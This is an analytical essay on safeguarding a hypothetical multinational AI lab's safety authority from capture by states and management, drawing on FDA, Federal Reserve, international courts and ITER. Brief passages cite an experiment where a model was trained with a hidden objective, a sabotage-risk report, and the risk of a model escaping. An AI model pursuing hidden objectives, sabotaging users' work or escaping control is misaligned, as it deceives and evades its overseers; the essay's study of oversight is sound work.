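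Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal audit team. In the joint lab, auditors may depend on the same managers or governments as the dissenter, so the ombudsman should choose three people from a pool of cleared outsiders, including one from the dissenter's list. None should come from a state that the complaint concerns. The panel would have ten working days to rule on whether the evidence supports the disputed finding, with one extension of ten working days if it can name a study that might settle the question. If the evidence does not support the finding, the five members would have to correct it and vote again with the panel's report available to them.

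Whether work should stop while the panel considers a dissent depends on the stage. A dissent filed before a checkpoint should keep the work from passing that checkpoint until the panel has ruled, like any other unresolved technical dispute. If training is already under way, the ombudsman could extend the brief halt that any member of staff can order under Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Engineers can save the model and resume later, so the main effect of a few days' pause is that computers sit idle. A dissent against a refusal should never allow the work to start before the ruling.

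The most serious objection is delay, because a state could now hold up a model with one cooperative secondee, when it would otherwise need two of the authority's members. At the NRC's pace, a single dissent and appeal could hold up a model for 45 weeks, nearly twice as long as the three rounds of tests in the earlier example. The shorter limits reduce this to four weeks. The lab should also hear all dissents about one checkpoint together and, like the NRC, reject a repeated complaint unless it contains significant new information. Four weeks would still be a long delay just before a release, but ten or 20 working days may also be too short for a difficult question about a model's internals. If the time runs out without an answer, the usual burden of proof should apply and the checkpoint should stay closed.

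The lab would be wiser to follow the NRC's rule against considering a dissenter's motive than to investigate motives to discourage sabotage. A secondee who files on a ministry's orders may still have found a real fault, and an honest secondee would hesitate to file if she expected questions about her loyalty. The lab should punish only someone who knowingly invents evidence, and only after a separate hearing.

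Each dissent would also put sensitive results in front of at least five more people. The panel could read them in a secure room, but a formal channel doesn't prevent leaks. At the State Department, the message about Syria reached the press, as did a 2017 message, signed by about 1,000 employees, against President Trump's travel ban. But most of the dissent cases that Cronin and Afifi studied ended up with member states or the media after the internal process had failed. Nobody knows whether a channel that produced a ruling would cause more leaks than it prevented, though it would give a worried evaluator a reason to wait four weeks before going to the press.

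## Telling captured assent from genuine agreement in the decision record

A dissent channel helps only if somebody uses it. Suppose the nine-state lab's safety authority has approved 40 checkpoints, each time by five votes to none, and nobody has filed a dissent. The members may have genuinely agreed, or the record may contain captured assent, which is approval that comes from pressure, dependence or missing information.

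A record of 40 unanimous approvals looks the same whether the reasons for it were innocent or not. All the models may have been well within the board's risk limit. The authority's early questions may have led developers to fix problems before the vote, or management may have held back any model it expected the authority to refuse. But the members may also have followed a respected colleague, worried about their next job or never seen the failed tests.

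### Forty approvals without a dissent

Some arithmetic shows how much the count can reveal. Assume that honest review would produce a dissent in 10% of approvals and captured review in only 1%. The chance of 40 approvals in a row without a dissent is then:

**honest review: 0.90^40 ≈ 1.5%**

**captured review: 0.99^40 ≈ 67%**

The record is about 45 times as likely under capture as under genuine agreement. The odds of capture are therefore about 45 to 1 only if the two seemed equally likely beforehand. Someone who initially put the probability of capture at 10% should now put it at about 83%.

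The result depends heavily on how often honest review produces a dissent, which nobody knows. If it does so in only 5% of approvals, the chance of an unbroken run rises to 13%, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1, and the same person should put the probability of capture at about 37%.

The calculation also assumes that the 40 approvals are independent, which they would not be in this lab. Each model has four checkpoints, so 40 approvals could cover only ten models. A member who was satisfied with a model before training will often be satisfied with it afterwards, for the same reasons. In the extreme case, a member's first approval of a model guarantees the other three, and the record contains ten independent pieces of evidence instead of 40.

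| Honest dissent rate | Ratio for 40 independent approvals | Ratio for ten models whose four votes always match |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 5% | 5.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

An investigator who is unsure how often an honest authority would dissent should not pick a middle value. If dissent rates of 10% and 2% seem equally plausible, the likelihood ratio favoring capture after 40 independent approvals is only about 3 to 1, because a long run without dissent is also evidence that the honest rate is low.

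Looking only at approvals can mislead too. Approving a model takes four votes out of five, so a case with two dissents ends in refusal or delay and never appears among the approvals. Forty unanimous approvals would look much less suspicious if the authority had also refused ten models. The investigator should count every case that reached the authority, including cases management withdrew.

### How often honest experts disagree

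No AI lab can supply an honest dissent rate, and experience elsewhere suggests that the rate depends on how a committee votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. Since then, they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes afterwards.

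Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often members followed the people who voted before them. In their data, which covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs, 48% of questions ended in a unanimous vote under the old procedure, compared with 29% under the new one. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about half of members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of votes would have gone the other way if members had not seen how others voted. In one of their simulations, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 28.5% to 42.6%.

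Temporary members were more likely than regular members to be influenced by earlier votes (55% versus 38%). This is another argument against rotating the authority's members too quickly.

Copying earlier votes may be only part of the explanation. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined the transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings held between 1999 and 2016. It found that discussions covered a wider range of subjects after the change, which accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Members who could no longer wait to see how others voted had more reason to ask them questions beforehand. The share of questions that speakers addressed to a particular voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and quieter members spoke more.

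The recommendations also seem to have improved. Under the old procedure, 8.6% of the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 3.4% under the new one. Among drugs initially without a boxed warning, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%. The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change, up from 67%, so they had not simply become stricter.

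These comparisons have no control group, because every committee changed its procedure at once. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years, and problems with newer drugs had had less time to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for time on the market, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals did not.

Members can also influence one another before a vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on an FDA panel for heart devices, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple imitation would produce the opposite. But the analysis covered only votes with a minority, so it could not detect cases where discussion had made everyone vote the same way. The safety authority should vote simultaneously, which takes almost no effort, and should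 also vary and record the speaking order.

Even recorded dissents understate disagreement. *The FOMC* (Meade 2005) compares votes on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, with transcripts of what members said from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. In the corrected figures, voting members spoke against his interest-rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Participants without a vote at a given meeting disagreed 19.3% of the time. The original article had put the 11.8% figure at 28%, which shows how hard it is to measure disagreement from transcripts.

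Meade suggests several reasons why a member might object and then vote yes. The disagreement might be small, or the member might fear that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or hope to influence a later meeting. The University of Texas's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) stresses the unusual power of the chair. None of these explanations involves capture. The gap between private and recorded disagreement can be much wider elsewhere. In the late 1800s, US Supreme Court justices disagreed in 40% of their private votes and 9% of their published ones.

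Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, tried to measure this hidden dissent automatically. They trained a language model on transcripts from 1976 to 2018 to predict each member's vote from the difference between the member's words and the chair's, and used the predicted probability of a "no" as a disagreement score. The model was right about 84% of the time on transcripts it had not seen, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for 93% of the original votes, since only 6.9% were dissents. Better evidence for the method is that the scores rose with inflation and fell with unemployment, as we would expect of real disagreement, while the official votes showed no such pattern. A safety authority with five members and a few dozen cases could not train a model like this, but an investigator could read its discussions for the same hidden dissent.

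### When members know that others will read the record

Keeping a fuller record may change what people say. Until October 1993, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee believed that the Fed erased the tapes of their meetings. Greenspan then revealed that staff had been keeping transcripts, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them five years after each meeting. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice dissent. Their 2004 working paper found this for both interest rates and the committee's signals about future policy.

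In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) followed the 19 members who were serving when the policy changed. After the change, in the part of the meeting where they debated what to do, these members asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements, but spoke about 30% more words. The debate had become more like a series of prepared speeches. Part of the drop in questions and statements may be due to the transcripts, because the Fed also began to edit them lightly and may have removed short interruptions.

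Hansen and colleagues got around this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones, who had less need to impress anyone. Newer members interrupted less and used less dissenting language in the policy debate. But they also came better prepared, discussed more topics and used more figures when the committee reviewed the economy, and they became more influential. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

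The safety authority would have a harder version of this problem. Its members might worry about how a home ministry or future employer would react next month, whereas a central banker might worry about looking foolish in five years. If the authority recorded everything said in its meetings, members might also settle the matter privately beforehand. The authority would do better to record written opinions and reasons instead of a full transcript, and to delay releasing names.

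### Votes that follow national interest

If states have captured the authority, we would expect its members to vote differently when their home state has something at stake. International courts provide the best test, because many publish how each judge voted.

In 2005 Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges on the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, voted for their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party to the case. The judges also tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. This is strong evidence that the judges were biased, but not that their governments instructed them. A government may choose a judge who already shares its view of the law, particularly since a country with no judge on the court can appoint one for its own case.

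Erik Voeten reached a more encouraging conclusion in 2008 from dissents at the European Court of Human Rights. He found no evidence that judges systematically used their votes for geopolitical ends, and judges from former socialist countries were more likely to find against their own governments. But he did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their home state. Judges then served renewable six-year terms. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term.

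The lab could run a similar test. Suppose a member comes from a state where a company sells a competitor to the lab's software model. The member votes to refuse 5 of the 10 models that compete with that company, and 4 of the 40 others. If the other members vote to refuse about 10% of both groups, the member's higher refusal rate for competing models needs explaining. If the others also vote to refuse half of the competing models, those models may be more dangerous. The test would be useless for a member who had ruled on only two or three such models, so it might take years to produce an answer.

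The finding would also depend on how the investigator defines an interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* looked at FDA advisers' financial ties to drug companies. Under the agency's narrow definition, advisers with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader definition they were significantly less likely to. The authority should therefore list each state's interest in a model before the vote, so that nobody can later choose a definition that produces the result they want.

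Shielding may leave no vote to examine, so a better sign of it would be a member who regularly requests demanding tests but requests none when their home state's armed forces want the model.

Publishing votes by name makes it possible to check the authority's members for national bias, but it also lets each government see whether its national voted as the government wished. The EU's Court of Justice issues a single judgment without dissents, which protects its judges but prevents anyone from checking them for national bias. Giving each member of the authority one long, non-renewable term would reduce this conflict between checking members and protecting them.

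### Signs of capture by management

Capture by management should be most visible in the timing of approvals, the wording of findings and the treatment of conditions. Each sign has an innocent explanation that an investigator would have to rule out.

Studies of American drug approval counted the approvals that bunched before deadlines. The same count would be easy to make for a lab's safety authority, but it would prove little about capture, because developers also finish their work just before deadlines. It would be more worrying if the last-minute approvals rested on fewer tests than the others, or if the models approved at the last minute later caused more trouble.

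Comparing drafts can help separate correction from pressure. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model recognised the test in 12 of 50 runs, and the final finding mentions only "limited signs of test awareness". A new experiment might justify the milder wording. An investigator could list every important change between the first draft and the last, with its direction and the evidence for it. If 28 of 30 changes favoured approval and only four of those cited new evidence, the authority would need to explain the other 24. A majority of favourable changes would not be enough to show pressure, because developers are supposed to answer objections.

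Members with doubts about a model can approve it and keep those doubts on record by attaching a condition, such as an extra test within 60 days. If nobody runs the test and the model stays in use, the condition served mainly to make approval easier. Even a condition that works can take a long time to have an effect. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker confirm the benefit. The trial failed to confirm it in 2019, but the approval did not end until 2023. The FDA had proposed withdrawal in 2020, so the delay does not show that the company had captured the agency. At the lab, permission to use a model could instead expire automatically if a condition was not met by its deadline.

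These signs do not always show who captured the authority, since a government may have acted through the director-general. The register of outside contacts may be the only way to tell.

### What the record should contain

An investigator could carry out these tests if the authority kept the following for every case:

1. Each member's sealed opinion, written before the members discuss the case, with a provisional vote, an estimate of the risk and the most serious doubt.
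2. Every draft of the safety case and of the authority's finding, with the author and reason for each important change.
3. Every request for data or further tests, with the answer or the reason for refusing it.
4. The simultaneous final vote, a statement from anyone in the minority, and an explanation from anyone whose vote differs from their sealed opinion.
5. Each condition of approval, who must meet it, the deadline and the result.
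6. What happened to the model over the following years, including incidents and flaws that later tests revealed.

Sealed opinions, written before members discuss a case, would add the most to a bare count of votes. Suppose five members give 40 unanimous approvals, and 30 of their 200 sealed opinions had favoured refusal. If 27 of those 30 changed after a new test or a repair to the model, the unanimity came from careful work, but if 27 changed without any new evidence, somebody should ask what happened in the discussion. A good argument should also count as a reason, provided the member writes it down, because members ought to change their minds when a colleague points out a mistake.

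Sealed opinions cannot reveal capture that happened before they were written. A member who has come to trust the developers too much will write a sincerely favourable opinion, and members can agree in advance what to write. The staff's own estimates might help, since the Fed's participants without a vote voiced more disagreement than the voters did. But the staff may share the members' outlook.

Later outcomes are also less useful than they appear, because a good outcome may be luck and refused models produce no outcomes. It would help to check members' individual estimates against later tests. If members repeatedly say that a capability is absent and tests then find it, their judgement is poor even if nobody has been harmed.

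The ombudsman could keep the opinions sealed until a model has passed its last checkpoint, then give the governing board the totals without names. Because there are only five members, a government might still guess who wrote what, so the ombudsman should combine the totals for several models before reporting them. This delays the discovery of capture, perhaps by a year or more. The record could show that decisions shifted towards somebody's interest, but it would seldom prove the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for a charge of capture.

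### Planted test cases

The most direct way to learn whether a reviewer would object to a bad case is to submit one. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had tested three commercial boards that protect people in medical research. It sent them a proposal for an invented study in which surgeons would pour a gel into patients' abdomens. Two boards rejected the proposal, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. The test showed that the agreement of Coast's members was worth little, and showed it more clearly than any count of their earlier votes could have.

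In the joint lab, the ombudsman could hire outside specialists to prepare safety cases with deliberate flaws, such as an omitted failed run or a test that the model had seen during training. The authority's members would know that some cases were planted, but not which ones. Suppose a careful authority would catch 80% of the flaws and a captured or careless one 30%. The captured or careless authority would then be about 56 times as likely as the careful one to catch exactly one flaw in five. Five planted cases could provide as much evidence as the 40 unanimous approvals did under the most favourable assumptions.

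The 80% and 30% are guesses too, but the ombudsman can improve on them by giving the same cases to an independent panel. If the panel also misses a flaw, the flaw was probably too hard to find. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed. An authority might also fail a planted test because it lacks that kind of access, even if its members are independent.

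The ombudsman could separate capture from incompetence by preparing pairs of cases with flaws that are equally hard to catch, then choosing at random which case in each pair to attach to an urgent release. An authority that caught the flaws only when nobody was waiting for the model would be responding to pressure. Other pairs could vary which state stood to gain. This would come close to testing whether the authority would have decided the same way if a different party had benefited, a comparison that real cases seldom allow.

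Planted cases have serious drawbacks. They take time the authority needs for real models, and convincing ones require help from some of the lab's engineers, who might warn management. A member might also dismiss a real warning as another drill. With only a few models a year, five fake ones would be hard to hide, so the ombudsman would mostly have to alter documents in practice copies of real cases. The ombudsman would also have to cancel each exercise before any approval took effect.

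### AI risk reports with an outside review

AI companies have begun to publish parts of such a record. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging their users' work. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one from METR and one from an internal team whose job was to challenge the company's safety arguments. Both accepted the overall estimate but criticised parts of the reasoning.

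This is more informative than a simple endorsement, since readers can see which arguments the reviewers found weak. But it doesn't show that the review could have changed a decision, because METR assessed Claude Opus 4 after it had gone on sale in May. An authority that gives its opinion at a checkpoint has more influence, but also faces more pressure to agree.

When a company must approve a reviewer's report before publication, readers have less reason to treat the absence of a criticism as agreement, even if the company never removed one. METR's report on GPT-5, for example, needed OpenAI's approval.

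The published documents on the 2025 pilot do not appear to include METR's first written comments, so outsiders cannot tell how much either side changed its position before the final version. Anthropic and METR could publish those comments and a list of the changes that followed. Reviewers who expect publication might be more cautious in their first comments, as the Fed's newer members were in debate, so it would be better to publish the comments some months after the final report.

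## Protecting the authority from states and from management at once

Many safeguards against capture take a power away from one overseer and so have to give it to someone else. A reporting line that bypasses management, for example, leaves the safety authority more dependent on the member states. If the lab keeps government secondees out of the authority, it will have to recruit more people from its research teams, who may already trust management too much.

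### One authority with several masters

Economists speak of common agency when several principals try to influence the same agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled this in two papers in 1986. In one of them, each principal offers the agent a reward for each decision it might take. The agent then tends to choose the decision with the greatest total value to itself and the principals who made offers, regardless of how it affects anyone else.

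Suppose management would gain 100 from the approval of a model, a state whose armed forces want the model would gain 60, and a state with a competing company would lose 120. The supporters together have 40 more at stake than the opponent, so an authority that favored whichever side offered it more would approve the model even if it were unsafe. If the opponent stood to lose 180, the authority would refuse the model even if it were safe.

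Opposing pressures make it easier for the authority's members to stay honest. If k is 0.2 for all three, the difference of 40 is worth 8 to the members, so they will stay honest only if honesty is worth at least 8 to them. Without the opposing state, they would have to resist 160, and honesty would have to be worth at least 32. The lab can therefore gain something by setting its overseers against one another, but it can't rely on their interests to balance for every model.

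Member states also compete with one another for influence over international officials. *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats* (Urpelainen 2012) models governments that individually reward or punish these officials. The contest uses up resources, and some governments may refuse to delegate anything because they expect others to have more influence. Governments may also limit the officials' autonomy, even if this leads to bad policy. In the model, states can restrain such influence only if those with less of it can credibly promise to compensate those with more.

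The lab would therefore have to give its most powerful member something in return for leaving the authority alone. Forethought's plan offers the United States half of the datacentres and a majority of the votes. These are poor concessions because they give back the influence that the other states wanted to restrain. A larger share of the profits without extra votes would be safer.

Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, argues that suspicion alone can start a race for influence, just as it can start an arms race. Her remedy comes from coalition governments, where one party's junior minister often watches another party's senior minister. The European Commission has used similar arrangements, but Kleine calls her archival evidence on the Commission a plausibility probe rather than a full test. In the lab, an evaluator in charge of military tests could have a deputy from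 a state with different interests.

Kleine also points out that states sometimes let one another dominate the subjects each cares about most, instead of competing for influence. That may be harmless in trade or farming, but it would be dangerous in a safety authority, because two governments could agree not to look closely at each other's military models and neither would have a reason to complain.

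In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson found that international officials often help design new international bodies, and that governments tend to have less control over those bodies as a result. The joint lab's first executives would probably help write its charter too. They would have good reasons to protect the authority from governments but fewer to protect it from themselves, so people who will never work for the lab should draft the clauses on data, staff and budget.

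Protecting the authority's competence can also make it harder to control. In *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue that competent agents are hard to control because their principals need them, while tight control keeps agents from developing their abilities. An authority of five members who read only management's test results would be easy to control but would miss a lot. If those members had 50 evaluators and their own computing power, the board would struggle to replace them.

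More information would not fully solve this problem. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) stresses that a competent agent has power through the benefits it can provide and the trouble it can cause. The board would have more choice if the outside panel could run the same tests as the authority, although both would then need some of the same scarce specialists.

### Nine safeguards against four threats

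The marks in the table show how each safeguard would affect the four main threats. They are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, and a different version of a safeguard could deserve a different mark.

| Safeguard | Obstruction by one state | Shielding by one state | Joint pressure for speed | Capture by management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment:** the board chooses members instead of the director-general | Harm: a state can bargain for an ally's seat | Harm: an ally can neglect the tests a state fears | No effect: the board and the director-general both want speed | Help: members do not owe management their jobs |
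| **Removal:** only a tribunal can dismiss members, for misconduct | Help: a state can't threaten a member who approves a rival model | Help: a state can't dismiss a member for testing a military model | Help: nine impatient governments still need proof of misconduct | Harm: the board can't replace members who have grown too trusting |
| **Budget:** the treaty fixes a share of money and computing power | Help: a state can't punish an approval | Help: the authority can pay for unwelcome tests | Help: a late ruling costs the authority nothing | Help: management can't ration its tests |
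| **Reporting line:** all nine states and the director-general receive findings at once | Harm: early doubts give a state material for an objection | Help: no state can suppress a finding alone | No effect: every recipient wants an approval | Help: management can't edit a finding first |
| **Evidence rule:** every refusal needs hard evidence | Help: vague worries can't stop a model | Harm: a state that prevents a test also prevents the evidence | Harm: doubters must prove the danger quickly | Harm: management holds most of the evidence |
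| **Data access:** the authority searches all logs and runs its own tests | Help: it can check a state's claim | Help: it can notice a missing test | No effect: governments can knowingly accept a higher risk | Help: management can't select the results |
| **Publication:** the lab publishes the risk limit and unclassified findings | Help: outsiders can compare a state's objections | No effect: the state will classify the finding | Help: outsiders can object when no member does | Help: outside experts can spot weak reasoning |
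| **Dissent channel:** staff can obtain a ruling from an outside panel | Harm: one secondee can delay a model for weeks | Help: staff can report an order to skip a test | Help: the panel has no deadline to meet | Help: staff can bypass superiors whom management has won over |
| **Outside review:** experts whom management neither chooses nor pays check the case | Help: they can expose a weak objection | No effect: the host state can refuse them clearance | Help: they do not share the lab's schedule | Help: some have no career in AI to protect |

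A protected budget is the only safeguard that helps against all four threats, so the founders should settle it first. Setting the budget as a fixed share of the lab's income would give the authority a small interest in the lab's growth. A fixed sum adjusted for inflation would avoid this but might not keep up with the cost of testing.

Requiring hard evidence for every refusal does the most harm. The lab should apply that rule only when a state formally requests an extended pause, which is where it helps, and otherwise leave the burden of proof on the developers. Board appointments would do less harm if an outside body, such as a group of national science academies, drew up the shortlist. The academies might favour candidates like themselves, but a government would find it harder to place an ally on the board.

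### How many states should be able to raise an alarm

A veto request from a member state could require the support of one state or of several. Suppose that each of the nine states independently wants to obstruct a given safe model with probability 5%. The chance that at least one does is:

**1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%**

If three states must act together, misuse requires at least three of the nine to want it. Subtracting the chances that none, one or two do gives:

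**1 − 0.630 − 0.299 − 0.063 ≈ 0.8%**

The same rule also blocks some honest warnings. If the model has a real hazard and each state independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, a one-state trigger produces an alarm 96% of the time, while a three-state trigger does so only 54% of the time.

| States needed | Chance of misuse on a safe model | Chance of an alarm about a real hazard |
|---|---|---|
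| One | 37% | 96% |
| Two | 7% | 80% |
| Three | 0.8% | 54% |
| Four | 0.06% | 27% |

The better choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hazard that only a state's alarm would catch. A one-state trigger is then better than a three-state trigger if a missed alarm is more than about 85 times as harmful as a needless pause. A missed alarm could easily be that harmful if the model might escape, but probably not if the model might embarrass the lab.

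These figures assume that the states act independently, but allies do not. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's plan are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. They might all read the same report about a model and reach the same conclusion. The next table treats a bloc as a single actor with the same 5% and 30% probabilities.

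| Situation | Misuse, one state needed | Misuse, three needed | Alarm, one needed | Alarm, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent states | 37% | 0.8% | 96% | 54% |
| Five allies act as one, four states act alone | 23% | 5% | 83% | 36% |
| Three blocs of three | 14% | 14% | 66% | 66% |
| Four states agree to keep quiet about a hazard | 37% | 0.8% | 83% | 16% |

With a five-state alliance, the three-state trigger does worse in both respects. Misuse is about six times as likely, because the allies can meet the threshold by themselves, and an honest alarm is less likely, because the allies have one chance to notice the hazard instead of five separate ones. In the last row, a shielding state persuades three friends to stay silent. Any one of the other five states could still raise the alarm under the one-state rule, but under the three-state rule the alarm would fail about 84%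 of the time.

Allies can also sign each other's requests as favours. If any state that wants to obstruct can get two allies to sign, a three-state trigger is misused as often as a one-state trigger. Requiring the signatures to come from different alliances would help a little, but somebody would have to decide which states count as allies.

The lab could get most of the benefit of both rules by making the length of the pause depend on how many states request it. One state could obtain a two-week pause, and three states could extend it to 24 weeks. Even if obstructing states always used the full time, a safe model would be delayed by less than a week on average, compared with about nine weeks if one state could demand all 24. A real hazard would still have a 96% chance of causing at least a short pause. After two weeks, the authority could keep the checkpoint closed on its own judgement if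 the safety case did not address the warning.

Forethought's plan comes close to both extremes. If any one founder's leader could use the kill switches alone, the switches would work as a one-state trigger. The plan would also encrypt each model's weights, if that proves feasible, and give every founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Four founders could then keep a dangerous model locked, but if states report independently at the rate assumed here, that many would object only 27% of the time.

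Mehta would have the controls on a model tighten automatically when a test result crosses a threshold declared in advance. No state could start or prevent this response at the time, though states and management would all try to influence the threshold beforehand. The trigger would also miss any hazard for which nobody had written a test.

### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in southern France, is a multinational laboratory with a safety regulator it does not control. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the treaty that created ITER.

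ITER has legal immunities like those of other international organisations, but its treaty requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. The immunities do not weaken that duty, and the director-general is responsible for compliance. Independent auditors and a management assessor report only to the ITER Council, where the members vote, but they check finances and management, not the machine's safety.

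The French regulator, then called ASN, approved ITER's design in 2012 and later set "hold points", which are much like checkpoints in an AI lab. ITER's head of safety describes one in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022). ITER could not weld together the first two sections of its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, until ASN agreed. Perrier calls this weld irreversible.

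ITER sent its case on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022, ASN refused to lift the hold, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. It wanted better evidence that the concrete base could carry the finished machine, that the shielding would protect people from radiation, and that robots could safely weld sections whose edges did not match as designed. In its report on 2022, ASN said it had asked for an entirely new file and that, during inspections, it had found "a lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing faults.

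Neither ITER's management nor the governments paying for the machine could overrule this decision. An outside regulator can therefore resist both management and joint pressure for speed. ITER had to show that the vessel was safe, so the regulator did not have to prove that it would fail.

It is harder to tell how long the hold delayed ITER. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022) reports that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's head of engineering, expected assembly to resume that November, only a couple of months late. ITER then found corrosion in the vessel's thermal shields and, according to ASN, in 2023 removed the section it had installed in May 2022. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) dates the restart of core assembly to September 2024. ITER would have needed the repairs anyway, so the hold explains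 at most part of the delay. It may even have saved time, because the repairs would probably have been harder after welding.

An outside regulator still depends on what management tells it. Bécoulet said that ITER had been "trapped by giving too many details" about the shielding, and was considering a slight change to its level of communication. He explained, reasonably, that ASN had asked for safety margins and ITER had sent a detailed model of an unfinished design. But a developer that tells its regulator less because the regulator used what it was told sets a worrying precedent for an AI lab.

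Relations later improved. ITER's next director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, promised a culture that would not hide problems, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*. He wrote in 2025 that ITER had re-established trust with the regulator. In April 2026 the regulator, now called ASNR, agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from rules on pressure equipment. Council members expected the exemption to save time and money, according to ITER's account of a Council meeting.

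The exemption of ITER's vacuum vessel from fission-based rules had a good technical reason, though a favourable ruling after relations improve could look like capture. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) explains that the rules came from fission reactors, where pressure is the main load. Electromagnetic forces matter far more in ITER's vessel. ASNR will continue to oversee the vessel's design and manufacture.

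ITER's main weakness as a model for an AI lab is its dependence on the host. The Council needs Euratom's agreement for any decision on safety and licensing. Of ASN's five commissioners in 2022, France's president had appointed three and the presidents of the two houses of parliament the other two. The United States and Japan were helping to pay for the machine but had no say in who regulated it.

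The host's safety law can also be weaker than the other members would like. Physics Today reports that two experts on beryllium, a toxic metal then planned for the vessel's inner wall, left ITER. One said supervisors had ignored his advice. The other, Kathryn Creek, said managers had pressed her to weaken hers, and that France's limit for beryllium in workplace air was ten times the American and EU limit. Bécoulet replied that ITER would handle the metal in sealed conditions. ITER has since replaced it with tungsten.

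Nothing in these accounts suggests that France used its position to hold back the other members. France gains from hosting ITER, and the treaty restricts the project to peaceful purposes and requires it to share its scientific results. The host of a frontier AI lab would have much more reason to interfere, because it might have a competing company and armed forces that want a model. Choosing a host without a large AI industry would reduce this danger, but such a country might have fewer specialists and less electricity for datacentres. The lab could also copy ITER's rule that every member except the host may withdraw, since a host that left might keep the machines.

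### Three charters for the nine-state lab

Under a state-controlled charter, the governing board appoints the authority's members, sets their budget each year and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. Under a management-embedded charter, the authority is a department of the lab, and the director-general appoints its head. Its members can refuse a model, but they share offices, tools and career paths with the researchers.

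A split-powers charter divides powers among several bodies. The board chooses members from an outside shortlist and publishes the risk limit, while a tribunal handles dismissals. The treaty protects the budget. The authority runs its own tests, outside reviewers check them, and the ombudsman receives dissents. One state can obtain a two-week pause, and three states can extend it.

| Threat | State-controlled | Management-embedded | Split powers |
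|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Weak: a state needs only two allies among the members | Fairly strong: states have little hold over members, and the director-general wants the work to continue | Fair: a state can pause work briefly but needs support for more |
| Shielding | Weak: states can exchange silence for silence | Weak: a state can press the director-general, who needs its money | Fair: staff can alert the ombudsman, but the host controls clearances |
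| Joint pressure for speed | Weak: the governments can dismiss members who resist | Weak: the director-general has the same deadline | Fair: the tribunal and a 90-day wait for looser limits slow governments down, unless they amend the treaty |
| Capture by management | Fair: management can't affect careers but supplies most of the data | Weak: management controls careers, data and the calendar | Fairly strong: the authority has its own tests and budget, though its members may share management's hopes |

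Split powers offer the best protection overall, but reviewers embedded in management would be harder to obstruct and would probably understand new models sooner. The embedded charter might be good enough for a lab that mostly trained small models and whose members had no competing companies. It would be a bad choice for a lab near the frontier, where the director-general would have the most to gain from a hurried approval. The state-controlled charter suits the founders better than anyone else, which may be why several proposals resemble it.

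The full split-powers charter would also be expensive, and a lab of EFAI's size might struggle to pay for a tribunal, an ombudsman, a second test site and a pool of reviewers. The lab could start with a protected budget, direct access to test logs, simultaneous filing of findings and an existing staff tribunal, then add the rest before training larger models.

### A body that answers to nobody

An authority that neither states nor management can influence would be dangerous too. Its five members might reject almost every request to avoid blame, enforce their own political views, or use their knowledge of the lab's models for private gain. Voters could not remove them, and the more competent they were, the harder it would be for others to tell whether their refusals made sense.

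The lab can limit the damage by giving the authority power to refuse a model but not to release one. Release would need a vote of the governing board as well as the authority's approval, so five people who answered to no one could delay the technology but could not put it to use. Delay can still harm people, for example if the model would have helped to find a medicine, but it is easier to reverse than a model's escape because the board can appoint better members and try again.

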